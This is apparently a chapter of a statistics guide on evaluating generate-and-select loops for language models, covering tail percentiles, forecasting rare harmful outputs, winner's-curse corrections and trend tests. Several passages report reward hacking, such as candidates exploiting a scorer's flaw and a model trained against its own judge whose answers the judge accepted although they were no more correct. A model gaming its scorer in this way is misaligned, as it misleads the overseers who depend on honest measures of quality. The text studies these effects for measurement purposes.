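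The 5th percentile is the score that 5 per cent of outputs fall below. The experimenter can sort the scores and use two of them as the ends of a confidence interval for it. Among 160 independent scores, the number below the true 5th percentile follows a binomial distribution with mean 8, and it lies between 3 and 13 with probability 95.7 per cent. The interval therefore runs from the third-lowest score to the fourteenth-lowest, typically from about 2.0 to 3.1 in the running example. This method assumes no particular shape for the distribution. As *Tight Distribution-Free Confidence Intervals for Local Quantile Regression* (2023) notes, the distribution doesn't even have to be continuous, so the method also works for whole-number ratings.

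*Beyond Point Estimates* (2025) points out that a confidence interval for a low percentile exists only above a minimum sample size. At that minimum, the lower end of the interval is the lowest score in the sample, so one harsh rating can move it a long way. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* suggests about 700 values for an interval around the 99th percentile, and by symmetry the same number applies to the 1st.

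The average of the worst 5 per cent of scores falls when the outputs below the 5th percentile go from poor to catastrophic, while the 5th percentile itself stays the same. With 160 candidates, this is the average of the lowest eight scores. In finance it is called conditional value-at-risk, and *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) defines it as the average beyond a chosen percentile. The table compares the requirements, and its last column assumes normally distributed scores.

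| Target | Fewest candidates for a 95% interval | Candidates for a standard error of 0.11 points |
|---|---|---|
| Average | – | 160 |
| 10th percentile | 29 | 470 |
| 5th percentile | 59 | 710 |
| 1st percentile | 299 | 2,230 |
| Average of the worst 5% | – | 970 |

A tail average can have a guaranteed lower limit if the scale has a known bottom. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) reviews such limits, which hold for any distribution but are conservative. One standard version allows for the true share of very low scores to exceed the observed share by √(ln 20/(2n)), or 9.7 percentage points with 160 candidates, so it can't rule out that the worst 5 per cent of outputs all deserve 0. Ruling that out takes 600 candidates.

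The rate of candidates scoring below a threshold is the easiest target to explain, provided the experimenter sets the threshold before looking at the scores. Noori and colleagues show that the uncertainty relative to this rate grows without limit as the rate approaches zero. By their formula, estimating a rate of 5 per cent to within half its value takes about 290 candidates, while a rate of 1 per cent takes about 1,500.

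Rating noise biases all of these targets, and collecting more candidates does not reduce the bias. In the running example, the 5th percentile is 3.4 for true rewards and 2.7 for single ratings. The share below 2 is 0.13 per cent for true rewards and 1.7 per cent for single ratings, so about twelve in thirteen apparent failures come from noise. Averaging three ratings per candidate still gives an apparent rate of 0.47 per cent.

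For obvious failures, rating the low-scoring candidates again solves most of this problem with few extra ratings. The experimenter could collect new ratings for every candidate that scored below 3, about 13 of the 160, and judge those candidates by the new ratings alone. The first screening would almost never miss a candidate with a true reward of 0. It would miss a candidate with a true reward of 2 about one time in six, so milder failures need a higher cutoff.

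Comparing percentiles between rounds takes a different method, because intervals built from sorted scores do not carry over to the difference between two percentiles (*Resampling-free bootstrap inference for quantiles*, 2022). Bootstrapping the difference by resampling whole prompts works, but the interval is rough with only 20 prompts.

### Extrapolating to failures nobody has seen

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast failures from evaluations in which none occurred. They measure each query's risk as the probability p that a sampled answer shows the bad behaviour. A query that fails once in 10,000 answers looks safe in a small test, but its p is still higher than that of most queries.

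They convert p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and rank the queries. If S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, they assume that among the riskiest queries

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores, then extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the riskiest of n queries. Suppose the line gives a p of 0.06 per cent for the riskiest query in 100 and 1.1 per cent for the riskiest in 1,000, which correspond to scores of about −2.0 and −1.5. Each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.5 to the score, so the forecast p is 6.6 per cent for the riskiest in 10,000 and 19 per cent for the riskiest in 100,000.

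The straight line comes from extreme value theory. The distribution of the highest of many independent values approaches one of three families, if it settles into a stable shape at all, and one of these, the Gumbel family, has a tail of this form. Jones and colleagues justify choosing it by an analogy with the scaling laws of model training, which is suggestive at best. Normal distributions also belong to the Gumbel case, but their tails become straight only slowly. In the running example, one output in 100,000 has a true reward below 0.7. A line through the ten lowest of 1,000 true rewards would give a forecast of about 0.4 for this threshold, even without sampling error. A line fitted to single ratings would give −1.6, which is off the scale.

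For their main test, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and calculated the probability that four older Claude models would answer with a specific harmful sentence. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. The forecasts were within one order of magnitude 72 per cent of the time. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the normal-distribution method. Forecasts of how many queries would exceed a risk threshold were better, with an average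 error of about 0.8 orders of magnitude.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the typical shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 to a factor of 246 across models. Choosing the worst size exaggerates the problem, and they fitted the line to samples of only 44 prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues used. With a similar risk score on one of these models, the forecast was too low on average when fitted to 1,000 prompts and too high when fitted to 5,000 or 25,000.

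Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to two assumptions. The first is that the tail stays straight all the way to the forecast. This fails on a scale with a hard limit, because the line continues past the limit. The second is that the fitting sample contains the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. If one prompt in 1,000 triggers a separate kind of failure, a sample of 44 misses it 96 per cent of the time, and the other prompts may contain no information about it.

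Angell and colleagues got a more favourable result, but on a much easier test. They used 30 per cent of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70 per cent. The test was easier because the unseen set was only about twice as large as the evaluation set, and the random split put rewordings of the same request in both sets.

An extrapolation over one or two orders of magnitude is therefore useful as a warning but poor evidence that a generator is safe.

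### When the worst reward rises but the outputs are no better

Several changes can raise the minimum reward across rounds while the average candidate stays the same, so a rising minimum does not necessarily mean growing reliability. The table shows the expected scores in the running example.

| Change between rounds | Worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Five scored candidates per prompt instead of eight | 3.4 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
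| Three ratings per candidate instead of one | 3.4 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| Standard deviation of true reward falls from 1 to 0.5 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| All eight candidates rewrite one draft (correlation 0.5) | 3.3 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| Every candidate improves by 0.4 | 3.4 | 5.4 | 7.4 |

The worst score alone is not enough to distinguish these cases, but plotting all three together helps. If the best falls about as much as the worst rises, the scores have become less spread out or there are fewer of them. If the worst rises and the best stays the same, the loop may really be removing bad outputs. With 20 prompts, the worst reward has to rise by about 0.54 points to be significant, compared with 0.31 for the average, so none of the rises in the table could be reliably distinguished from chance.

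Using the same number of candidates and ratings in every round rules out the second and third rows. If some rounds have more candidates than others, the experimenter can compare the expected worst of k by applying the best-of-k subset estimator to the scores in reverse order. Candidates that crashed or a filter blocked should stay in the count with the lowest possible score, because dropping them removes the outputs that the worst reward is meant to capture.

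Lost diversity is harder to judge because it can have two causes. If true rewards vary less, bad outputs are rarer, which helps anyone who cannot risk one. But the candidates may also be similar because they are all rewrites of a single draft, and the next run may start from a much worse one. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter can restart the late-round generator several times, take one candidate from each restart, and compare their spread with the spread within a batch. If candidates from different restarts vary as much as those in round 1 did, the risk of a bad output has not fallen.

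## Why the selected candidate scores too high, and how to correct it

A loop that keeps the highest-scoring candidate selects for both quality and lucky ratings. The luck would not carry over to new ratings of that candidate, so the winning score overstates its true reward on average, even if every rating is unbiased.

### The size of the overstatement

Suppose the best of eight candidates for a prompt scores 7, two points above the average of 5. If true rewards and rating errors are both normally distributed, then

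expected true reward = average + reliability × (score − average)

With the running example's reliability of 0.5, this gives 6, so one of the two points is luck. On average, the highest of K scores lies g(K) standard deviations above the mean, where g(K) is the expected maximum from the earlier table. Multiplying that lead by the share that comes from error gives

overstatement = (1 − reliability) × standard deviation of observed scores × g(K)

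For eight candidates with one rating each, this is 0.5 × 1.414 × 1.424, or 1.01 points. The table gives averages for the running example, with each figure rounded separately.

| Candidates | Ratings per candidate | Winner's score | Winner's true reward | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 7.01 | 6.01 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 3 | 6.64 | 6.23 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 5 | 6.56 | 6.30 | 0.26 |
| 24 | 1 | 7.75 | 6.38 | 1.38 |
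| 64 | 1 | 8.31 | 6.66 | 1.66 |

More ratings per candidate lower the winning score but improve the winner. Rating 24 candidates once each, rather than eight candidates three times each, finds a slightly better winner if we ignore the resources needed to generate the extra candidates, but it more than triples the overstatement. A design that finds a good winner can therefore measure it poorly, which is a reason to separate selection from measurement.

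The last row is the running best after eight rounds. Half of its 1.30-point gain over round 1 is luck, and the other half comes from having more candidates to choose from.

If every round has the same numbers of candidates and ratings and the same spread of true rewards, the overstatement is equal across rounds and cancels when the experimenter compares the best scores of two rounds. It does not cancel if the candidates grow more alike. If the standard deviation of true reward fell from 1 to 0.5, the overstatement would rise from 1.01 to 1.27, and the winner's true reward would fall to 5.32.

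An ordinary confidence interval does not account for this selection bias. With 20 prompts, rating noise gives the winners' mean score a standard error of 0.22, so the interval would run from about 6.6 to 7.5, while the winners' true rewards average 6.01. Adding prompts narrows the interval but does not reduce the bias.

The size of the overstatement also depends on what the winning score is compared with. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a study of experiments that compare several treatments and adopt the best, separates the winner's own true value from the value of the truly best option. In the running example, the truly best of eight candidates has an average true reward of 6.42. The winning score is 0.59 above that and 1.01 above the winner's own true reward. The difference of 0.42 is the reward lost by sometimes picking the wrong candidate, and correcting the score afterwards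 cannot recover it.

### A loop in which nothing can improve

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate what a loop would report if none of its proposals were any better than the starting version. The loop scores the starting version and then N proposals, one after another, and accepts each proposal that beats the current version. All the versions are equally good, so every order of their scores is equally likely. The i-th score is therefore the highest so far with probability 1/i, and

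expected number of accepted changes = 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

With 99 proposals, the loop accepts 4.2 changes on average, and with 1,000 it accepts 6.5. If the errors are normal, the reported gain after 99 proposals averages 2.51 standard deviations of the scoring error. With single ratings like those in the running example, that would be 2.5 points on a 10-point scale, with no true gain. An experimenter should therefore expect the log to show a few accepted changes and a rising score even when the loop has made no true improvement.

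The result assumes that the errors of different versions are independent and come from the same continuous distribution. Real loops usually score every version on the same tasks, which makes the errors correlated. Chen and colleagues therefore call their result a reference point and not a bound, and they note that perfectly correlated errors would produce no accepted changes.

If the correlation is milder and all versions share part of their error equally, the shared part doesn't affect their order, so the loop still accepts 4.2 changes. Only the reported gain shrinks, to 1.77 standard deviations if the correlation is 0.5. Coarse scores reduce the number of accepted changes if the loop requires a strictly higher score, because a proposal will often tie with the current version on 16 right-or-wrong tasks. An experimenter can measure the figure for a particular loop by running the same loop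 with shuffled feedback or with proposals that cannot help.

### How much real loops overstate their gains

Hu and Tang measured the overstatement in keep-if-better loops. Two small language models, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by topic (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each loop ran for 20 rounds and used the same 16, 64 or 256 tasks for selection in every round. Examples of the model's mistakes came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. The held-out score came from another 600 tasks that no loop used. The table shows averages over eight runs, in percentage points.

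| Model and task | Excess of final selection score over held-out score, 16 tasks | Same, 256 tasks | Held-out gain, 16 tasks | Same, 256 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The excess was 1 to 5 points with 256 selection tasks, compared with 13 to 20 points with 16. On Banking77 with 16 tasks, the loops' own scores rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy did not improve.

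With 16 times as many tasks, the overstatement fell by factors of 4 to 13 in the four settings, roughly in line with the formula. Using that many more tasks cuts the standard deviation of the scoring error to a quarter. If candidates hardly differ in quality, the overstatement also falls by a factor of 4. If they differ a lot, reliability rises too, and the factor approaches 16.

The formula describes a single choice on fresh tasks, but two features of a real loop complicate it. First, the loop accepts a proposal only if it scores higher than the current version. Suppose a rewrite is truly one point worse and the scoring error has a standard deviation of one point. The loop accepts it about one time in six, and the error then averages 1.53 points, so the loop records a gain of about half a point when the true change is a loss of one point. This matters because most rewrites were harmful.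 After the first round, only 4 to 39 per cent of proposals improved on the current instruction.

Hu and Tang allowed for this filter when they calculated the expected overstatement of changes accepted in the first round. With 16 tasks, they calculated an average of 9.0 points and observed 9.1. The averages are close, but the calculation was off by several points in individual settings. On Banking77, for example, they calculated 7.0 points and observed 12.9, though from only four accepted changes.

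The loop also reuses its tasks, so luck can accumulate over the rounds. With 16 tasks, the current instruction's excess minus the starting instruction's excess averaged 7.6 points over the first three rounds and 13.6 points over rounds 11 to 20.

The problem also occurs with stronger models and better starting points. When the newer Qwen3.5-4B refined an already competent instruction in loops with 16 tasks, the reported gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the held-out changes were −1.5 and +0.2.

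The validation scores of two published prompt optimizers also overstated gains in held-out accuracy. With 16 validation tasks and a budget of 1,000 scored outputs, GEPA's validation scores implied gains of 38.8 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77, but the held-out gains were 19.2 and 1.2. With 256 tasks, the implied and held-out gains differed by at most 3 points. MIPROv2, which searches among a fixed set of proposed instructions, had validation scores that implied a 5-point gain on Banking77 for programs that were actually 1.6 points worse. These results don't cast doubt on the gains in the GEPA paper, which come from separate test sets.

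A small selection set did not always make the selected candidate worse. GEPA's held-out gains were about the same with 16 tasks as with 256, because scoring each program on fewer tasks let it try many more programs. After 2,250 scored outputs, it had found 91 programs with 16 tasks and nine with 256. For GEPA, the small set mainly made the reported score less accurate. On TREC, however, the keep-if-better loops and MIPROv2 produced better instructions with the larger set. Hu and Tang also tested stricter rules for accepting changes, but none reliably improved whole runs.

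In Hu and Tang's experiments, the loops changed only instructions, the largest model that wrote proposals had 27 billion parameters, and fixed rules decided whether each answer was right. The experiments did not cover agents, code or human ratings. Based on the formula, noisier scoring would probably increase the overstatement.

### Scoring the winner again

The simplest correction is to use the old ratings to choose the winner and new ones to report its reward. In the running example, rating each of a round's 20 winners once more adds 20 ratings to the 160 already used. The new scores average 6.01, which is correct, with a standard error of 0.22 for those 20 winners. Five new ratings per winner would reduce the standard error to 0.10.

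The reported figure has to exclude the old ratings, because averaging one old and one new rating would give 6.51 and keep half the bias. The experimenter also cannot use the new ratings to choose the winner. If an experimenter rates the top three candidates again and reports the highest new score, that score will also be overstated, because it was selected for being the highest.

The new ratings also have to come from different annotators. Suppose again that the error variance of 1 consists of 0.6 from an annotator's taste and 0.4 from random error. The overstatement of 1.01 splits in the same proportion, with 0.60 from taste and 0.40 from random error. If the original annotator rates the winner again, only the random part disappears, and the score averages 6.61. A second call to the same model judge likewise removes only the random part.

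When the candidate is an instruction or a program, much of the luck comes from the choice of tasks. Rating the same outputs again would not help, so the experimenter needs tasks that the loop never used for selection. The starting version needs the same test, because its selection score can also be far off. In the MIPROv2 experiments on TREC, the starting program's score on different sets of 16 tasks ranged from 30 points below its held-out accuracy to 7 points above it.

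Hu and Tang tested a small audit of this kind. They scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 unused tasks. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number a loop with 16 selection tasks uses on its candidates. Across 151 runs with 16 selection tasks, the loops' reported gains were 10.8 points too high on average. The audit removed this bias and cut the root-mean-square error from 15.5 points to 5.7.

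An error of nearly 6 points is still about as large as the average true gain in those runs, 6.2 points. A small part of the error comes from the reference score, which is itself estimated from 300 other tasks. Without that part, a 95 per cent interval around one audit result would extend roughly 10 points each way, and narrowing it to 4 points each way would take about 400 tasks. An audit on 64 tasks can therefore detect that a reported score is 15 points too high, but it can't confirm that a particular loop gained 5 points.

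The audit tasks also become less useful as they are reused. If the experimenter compares audit scores across all 20 rounds and reports the round with the highest score, they are using the audit set for selection.

### Corrections that need no new scores

Several methods estimate the overstatement from the existing scores when new ratings are impossible, for example because the annotators have left or because a reader has only the published data.

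*Shrinkage* applies the formula for expected true reward directly. The analyst multiplies the winner's lead over its group's average by the reliability. The correction therefore depends on an accurate estimate of reliability. If the true value is 0.5 but a small pilot gives 0.7, a winner that scored 7 is corrected only to 6.4 rather than 6. The method also assumes that true rewards have no unusual outliers. It can't distinguish a candidate that really is far better than the rest from a lucky one, so it lowers both scores. To reduce this problem in online experiments, *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) gives each experiment its own amount of shrinkage, which makes the results less sensitive to the initial assumptions.

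In Hu and Tang's loops, shrinkage reduced the average overstatement with 16 tasks from 10.8 points to 0.7, but the typical error only fell from 15.5 to 10.7. Shrinkage corrected too much on TREC, where the early gains were large and real, and too little on the other two datasets. On those two, luck on the reused tasks had inflated the current instruction's score, and its rewrites shared that inflation. Shrinkage relies on the differences between candidates, so it cannot remove an error they all share.

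*Cross-fitting* requires at least two ratings per candidate. The analyst splits each candidate's ratings into two halves, picks a winner with the first half and scores it with the second. The analyst then swaps the halves, repeats the process and averages the two scores. In each round, the winner is scored only with ratings that weren't used to pick it. But each choice uses only half the ratings, so the result describes a slightly worse winner than the analyst would pick with all of them. The two rounds may also produce different winners.

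*The bootstrap* repeats the selection on resampled data. The analyst draws ratings with replacement from each candidate's own ratings, picks the winner in this artificial data set, and records how far its score there exceeds its score in the real data. The average excess over many repetitions estimates the overstatement, and the analyst subtracts it from the winning score. This estimate tends to be too small because the observed scores are more spread out than the true rewards, so chance affects the choice of winner less in the artificial data than it did in the real selection. When all candidates are equally good, the standard bootstrap removes only about 71 per cent of the bias, even with many ratings.

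The next table compares the methods in the running example, with eight candidates and four ratings each.

| Method | True reward of the chosen candidate | Reported reward | Average error of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6.27 | 6.59 | +0.32 |
| New ratings for the winner | 6.27 | 6.27 | 0 |
| Shrinkage with the correct reliability | 6.27 | 6.27 | 0 |
| Choosing with two ratings, scoring with the other two | 6.16 | 6.16 | 0 |
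| Cross-fitting | 6.27 | 6.16 | −0.11 |
| Bootstrap | 6.27 | about 6.4 | about +0.1 |

Shrinkage is the most accurate of the methods that need no new ratings, but only because the example gives it the correct reliability and a normal distribution. If the reliability were estimated at 0.7 instead of 0.8, shrinkage would report 6.11, which is further from the true value than the cross-fitting estimate. Splitting the ratings once gives an unbiased estimate but selects a worse candidate.

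Berman and colleagues compared these methods in simulated experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants, and no method was best throughout. When the treatments were equally good, cross-fitting had the least bias. When they differed by 0.8 standard deviations or more, the uncorrected score was best, because the winner was usually clear and a correction only added noise. Between those extremes, the ranking depended on whether the aim was low bias, low overall error or a valid confidence interval. In simulations based on data from a commercial testing platform, where most treatments had no effect, cross-fitting was best at reducing bias in the estimate of the winner's own value, and shrinkage was best at reducing overall error. Candidates in a loop are often close in quality, so these results support correcting the score. An experimenter should choose the method before seeing the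 scores, because the methods can give different answers.

A last option is to calculate the overstatement from the formula and subtract it, but this requires the effective number of candidates, not the actual number. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* found an overstatement of up to 8.8 percentage points when the best of 100 prompts was selected on 100 tasks. A correction based on the actual number of prompts overshot so far that it was worse than no correction. This is plausible because the expected maximum is 2.51 standard deviations for 100 independent candidates but only 0.85 for three, which is close to the effective number in the preprint's pools. The preprint's correction for the effective number matched or beat the five other approaches on mean squared error.

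### SIREN: repeated splits with soft selection

A single split of the tasks into a selection half and a scoring half depends heavily on which tasks land in which half. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a protocol called SIREN that repeats the split and adds a confidence interval. It has five steps:

1. When the search is over, the experimenter freezes a shortlist of candidates and sets aside a pool of tasks that the search never used.
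2. The pool is split at random into two halves, ten times over.
3. In each split, the scores on one half determine a weight for every candidate on the shortlist, with higher weights for higher scores.
4. The other half provides new scores, and the result of the split is their weighted average. The final estimate is the average over all ten splits.
5. For the confidence interval, a bootstrap varies the weight of each task 2,000 times. A task can influence both the choice of candidate and its score, and the calculation includes both effects.

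The weights replace the usual choice of a single winner because the winner can change abruptly when two candidates are nearly tied. In simulations of near-ties, nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value between 93.7 and 96.0 per cent of the time with weights, but as little as 89.8 per cent with a single winner.

But the weights also change what the estimate measures. Each weight is proportional to e raised to the power of the candidate's score, and the scores are accuracies between 0 and 1. A candidate with an accuracy of 0.40 therefore gets only about 10 per cent more weight than one with 0.30. With this setting, SIREN reports something close to the average score of the shortlist, whereas most experimenters want the score of the candidate they will use. A sharper setting would give more weight to the top candidates, but it would also be closer to the abrupt choice that caused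 the poor intervals.

Xu and colleagues tuned prompts for eleven open models on mathematics and law questions and compared several ways of reporting the results. For mathematics prompts from a random search, the winner's uncorrected score was 3.06 points above a reference value, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.01 points of the reference on average. But the reference uses the same soft weights as SIREN. Picking a winner on half of the tasks and scoring it on the other half avoids the winner's curse, yet the resulting score, averaged over ten splits, was still 2.25 points above the reference. Most of the 3.06 points must therefore come from the difference between a winner and a weighted average, which leaves roughly 0.8 points for the winner's curse. The same subtraction gives 0.7 to 0.9 points in the other three combinations of subject and search method.

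Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison mixes the two effects. They also limit their guarantees to the frozen shortlist. The interval does not account for the different candidates that another search might produce, so it cannot replace independent runs.

For someone who will deploy one candidate, a plain held-out score is a more direct measure of that candidate's performance. SIREN is more useful for comparing tuning methods or budgets, where the claim is not about any single candidate.

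### Errors that two scorers share

All of these corrections address inflation from luck, which does not carry over to new data. They do not correct for a scorer's consistent biases, such as a bias toward long answers, which inflate scores on new tasks as much as on the old ones.

Chen and colleagues express this as a formula. They divide the error of the scorer inside the loop into a systematic bias and random noise, and use λ for the share of the bias that the scorer in the final evaluation also has. If the rest of the final scorer's error averages zero, then

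expected reported gain = true gain + λ × (average bias of the final version − bias of the starting version)

A final scorer with unrelated errors has λ = 0, and the same judge used in the same way has λ = 1. Suppose each accepted change makes answers slightly longer, and the judge's preference for length adds 0.1 undeserved points. After ten accepted changes, the gain measured by the same judge on held-out tasks is 1 point too high. If a different judge has half that preference, the gain it measures is 0.5 points too high.

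Choosing a judge from another company or model family does not guarantee a small λ. In an experiment described by Chen and colleagues, a model trained against its own judge. The judge accepted more and more of the model's answers, but a hidden check of their correctness found no improvement. Judges from other model families accepted the same wrong answers.

This kind of overstatement can occur without noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the data are exact and the analyst correctly uses separate data for choosing and evaluating. The analyst's model is accurate on past decisions but has the wrong shape, so it recommends an extreme option where its prediction is badly wrong. The predicted outcome is about as good as the best achievable one, but the actual outcome is zero. Selection moves the decision to where the model's error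 is largest, and a second estimate with the same flaw repeats the error.

Measuring λ requires a reference scorer whose errors are unrelated to the judge's bias. Chen and colleagues suggest a program that checks the claimed property, a panel of experts with known agreement, or a fixed set of labelled examples. In a writing experiment, the reference scores are usually human ratings of the selected outputs from the first and last rounds. If the gain between those outputs is 2 points in the judge's scores but 0.5 in the human ratings, about 1.5 points come from the judge's bias.

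A check against human ratings is imprecise unless the sample is fairly large. In the running example, with one human rating for each of the 20 winners in both rounds, the human estimate of the gain has a standard error of about 0.41. A check with that precision can reveal a large shared bias but can't confirm a small improvement.

### When more selection makes the outputs worse

With normally distributed errors, selecting from more candidates raises the winner's true reward, from 6.01 with eight candidates to 6.66 with 64, although the reported score is still too high. If the scorer makes rare, large errors, selecting from more candidates can lower the winner's true reward while its score keeps rising.

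Suppose one candidate in 100 exploits a flaw in the scorer and gets a score of 10, although its true reward is 0. The others are the same as before.

| Candidates per prompt | Winner's score | Winner's true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.05 | 4.95 |
| 8 | 7.24 | 5.54 |
| 16 | 7.87 | 5.32 |
| 64 | 9.11 | 3.50 |

With eight candidates per prompt, most prompts have no exploit among their candidates, and selection helps. With 64, nearly half the prompts have an exploit, and it is almost always selected. Scoring the selected candidates again with the same scorer would give each exploit another 10.

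Researchers call this reward-model over-optimization when the scorer is a model trained to predict human preferences. The standard reference is a 2023 paper by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used a large reward model in place of human judges so they could measure the true reward exactly. They then trained smaller reward models to imitate the large one and selected outputs by the smaller models' scores. As selection grew stronger, the true reward first rose and then fell.

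More recent work shows a milder failure, in which extra candidates stop helping. In *Majority of the Bests*, Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) drew 1,400 answers from a small model to each of a set of mathematics questions and used a reward model to choose among them. On one question, a single answer was right 30 per cent of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring answer raised this, but it stayed below 80 per cent however many answers were drawn. Wrong answers sometimes got very high rewards, and drawing more answers produced more of these. On about 175 of 500 questions, the highest-scoring of 64 answers was right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, so the outcome depended on which answers the model happened to produce.

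They propose a partial remedy for tasks with a definite final answer. Their method draws many smaller groups from the N outputs with replacement, finds the highest-scoring output in each group, and returns the final answer that occurs most often among those outputs. In 25 of 30 combinations of benchmark, language model and reward model, this was more accurate than taking the single highest-scoring output. One output with an unusually high score has less influence because it is missing from many of the groups. If the reward model consistently scores a common wrong answer above the correct one, the method will still return the wrong answer.

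Essays and other open-ended outputs have no final answers to count, so experimenters have to check for over-optimization directly. One way is to have people rate the winners at several strengths of selection, such as the best of 1, 8 and 64 candidates. If the judge's scores keep rising while the human ratings level off or fall, further selection with that judge is no longer improving the outputs.

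## Testing for steady improvement across rounds

"Steady improvement" can mean that the last round beats the first, that the trend is upward, that every round beats the one before, or that improvement has not levelled off by the end. Testing these claims takes very different amounts of data. The table shows how many candidates per round are needed to test each claim with 80 per cent power in a single run of the running example, if true reward rises by 0.1 points per round on every prompt and each candidate gets one rating.

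| Claim | Test | Candidates per round |
|---|---|---|
| The trend is upward | Slope of a line through all eight rounds | 38 |
| The last round beats the first | Paired difference between rounds 1 and 8 | 64 |
| Improvement had not levelled off | Slope of a line through rounds 5 to 8 | 314 |
| Every round beats the one before | Seven paired differences, all significant | about 5,800 |

All the tests need held-out scores, with the same number of candidates and ratings in every round, and none of them works on the running best.

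### The last round against the first

This claim calls for the earlier prompt-by-prompt comparison of rounds 1 and 8, with a test of whether the mean difference is above zero. A reader who has only the published standard errors can still calculate the paired one if the paper gives r, the correlation between the prompts' scores in the two rounds:

standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₈² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₈)

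Miller recommends reporting this correlation for comparisons between models. In the earlier example with prompts of varying difficulty, each round's average has a standard error of 0.25 and r is 0.8, so the formula gives the paired standard error of 0.158. Miller also gives a clustered version for prompts in related groups.

The experimenter has to choose the two rounds to compare in advance. If nothing improves and the experimenter compares round 1 with whichever later round scored highest, the chance of a "significant" rise goes up from 2.5 to about 11 per cent.

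Even a correct test of the last round against the first gives no information about the rounds between them. Romano and Wolf (2013), in *Testing for monotonicity in expected asset returns*, discuss the same problem for investments sorted into ordered categories. In their example, five categories have true average returns of 1.0, 1.5, 1.1, 1.4 and 1.6. The last is higher than the first, but the third is lower than the second. With enough data, a test of last against first would be significant, and a careless reader would conclude that returns rise throughout.

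### A trend across all rounds

A straight line fitted to the round averages uses the middle rounds as well as the first and last. The standard error of its slope is that of one round's average divided by √Σ(t − t̄)², where t is the round number and t̄ is its mean. For eight rounds the sum is 42, so the standard error is 0.112/√42, or 0.017 points per round. Over seven steps that is 0.121 points, compared with 0.158 for the difference between the first and last rounds. If the average rises by the same amount each round, a test of the slope can detect a total rise of 0.34 points with 80 per cent power. Comparing only the first and last rounds gives the same power for a rise of 0.44 points.

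A positive slope does not show that reward rose gradually. If reward jumps by 1 point after the first of eight rounds and then stays flat, the fitted line still rises by 0.58 points over the run. If the jump comes between rounds 4 and 5, the line rises by 1.33 points, more than the jump itself.

With several runs, a mixed-effects model can estimate the average slope and how much slopes differ between runs:

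average reward in round t of run r = a + aᵣ + (b + bᵣ) × t + error

Here a and b are the average starting level and slope over all possible runs, and aᵣ and bᵣ are the amounts by which run r differs from them. The analyst treats aᵣ and bᵣ as random draws and estimates their variances, so the conclusion about b extends beyond the observed runs. If all runs have the same rounds and numbers of candidates, fitting a line to each run and applying a t-test to the R slopes gives practically the same answer.

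Leaving out bᵣ forces every run to have the same slope, which can produce many false positives. Suppose the loop has no effect on average, but individual runs gain or lose with a standard deviation of 0.3 points by round 8, as in the earlier example. Without bᵣ, the test would show a significant trend nearly half the time. Including bᵣ corrects this, but scoring the middle rounds then helps little. Detecting an average gain of 0.25 points takes about 16 runs when the slope is fitted to all rounds and about 17 when only the first and last rounds are compared, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between runs.

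Rank tests do not assume that the trend is a straight line. Page's test treats each run as a block. The analyst ranks the rounds within each run from lowest to highest, multiplies each rank by the round number, and adds up the products over all rounds and runs. The sum is the statistic L. If the four rounds of a run average 5.0, 5.2, 5.1 and 5.4, their ranks are 1, 3, 2 and 4, and the run contributes 1 + 6 + 6 + 16 = 29 to L. The most a four-round run can contribute is 30, and the average over all possible orders is 25.

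With five runs of eight rounds, Page's L averages 810 if every order of the rounds is equally likely, and values above about 870 are significant at the one-sided 5 per cent level. For four to ten rounds, the usual normal approximation needs more than 12 runs, according to MRC CBU's statistics guide *Page's nonparametric trend test for levels of a repeated measures factor*. With fewer runs, the analyst can use exact p-values, which the function in R Documentation's *page.test* calculates for up to 22 rounds.

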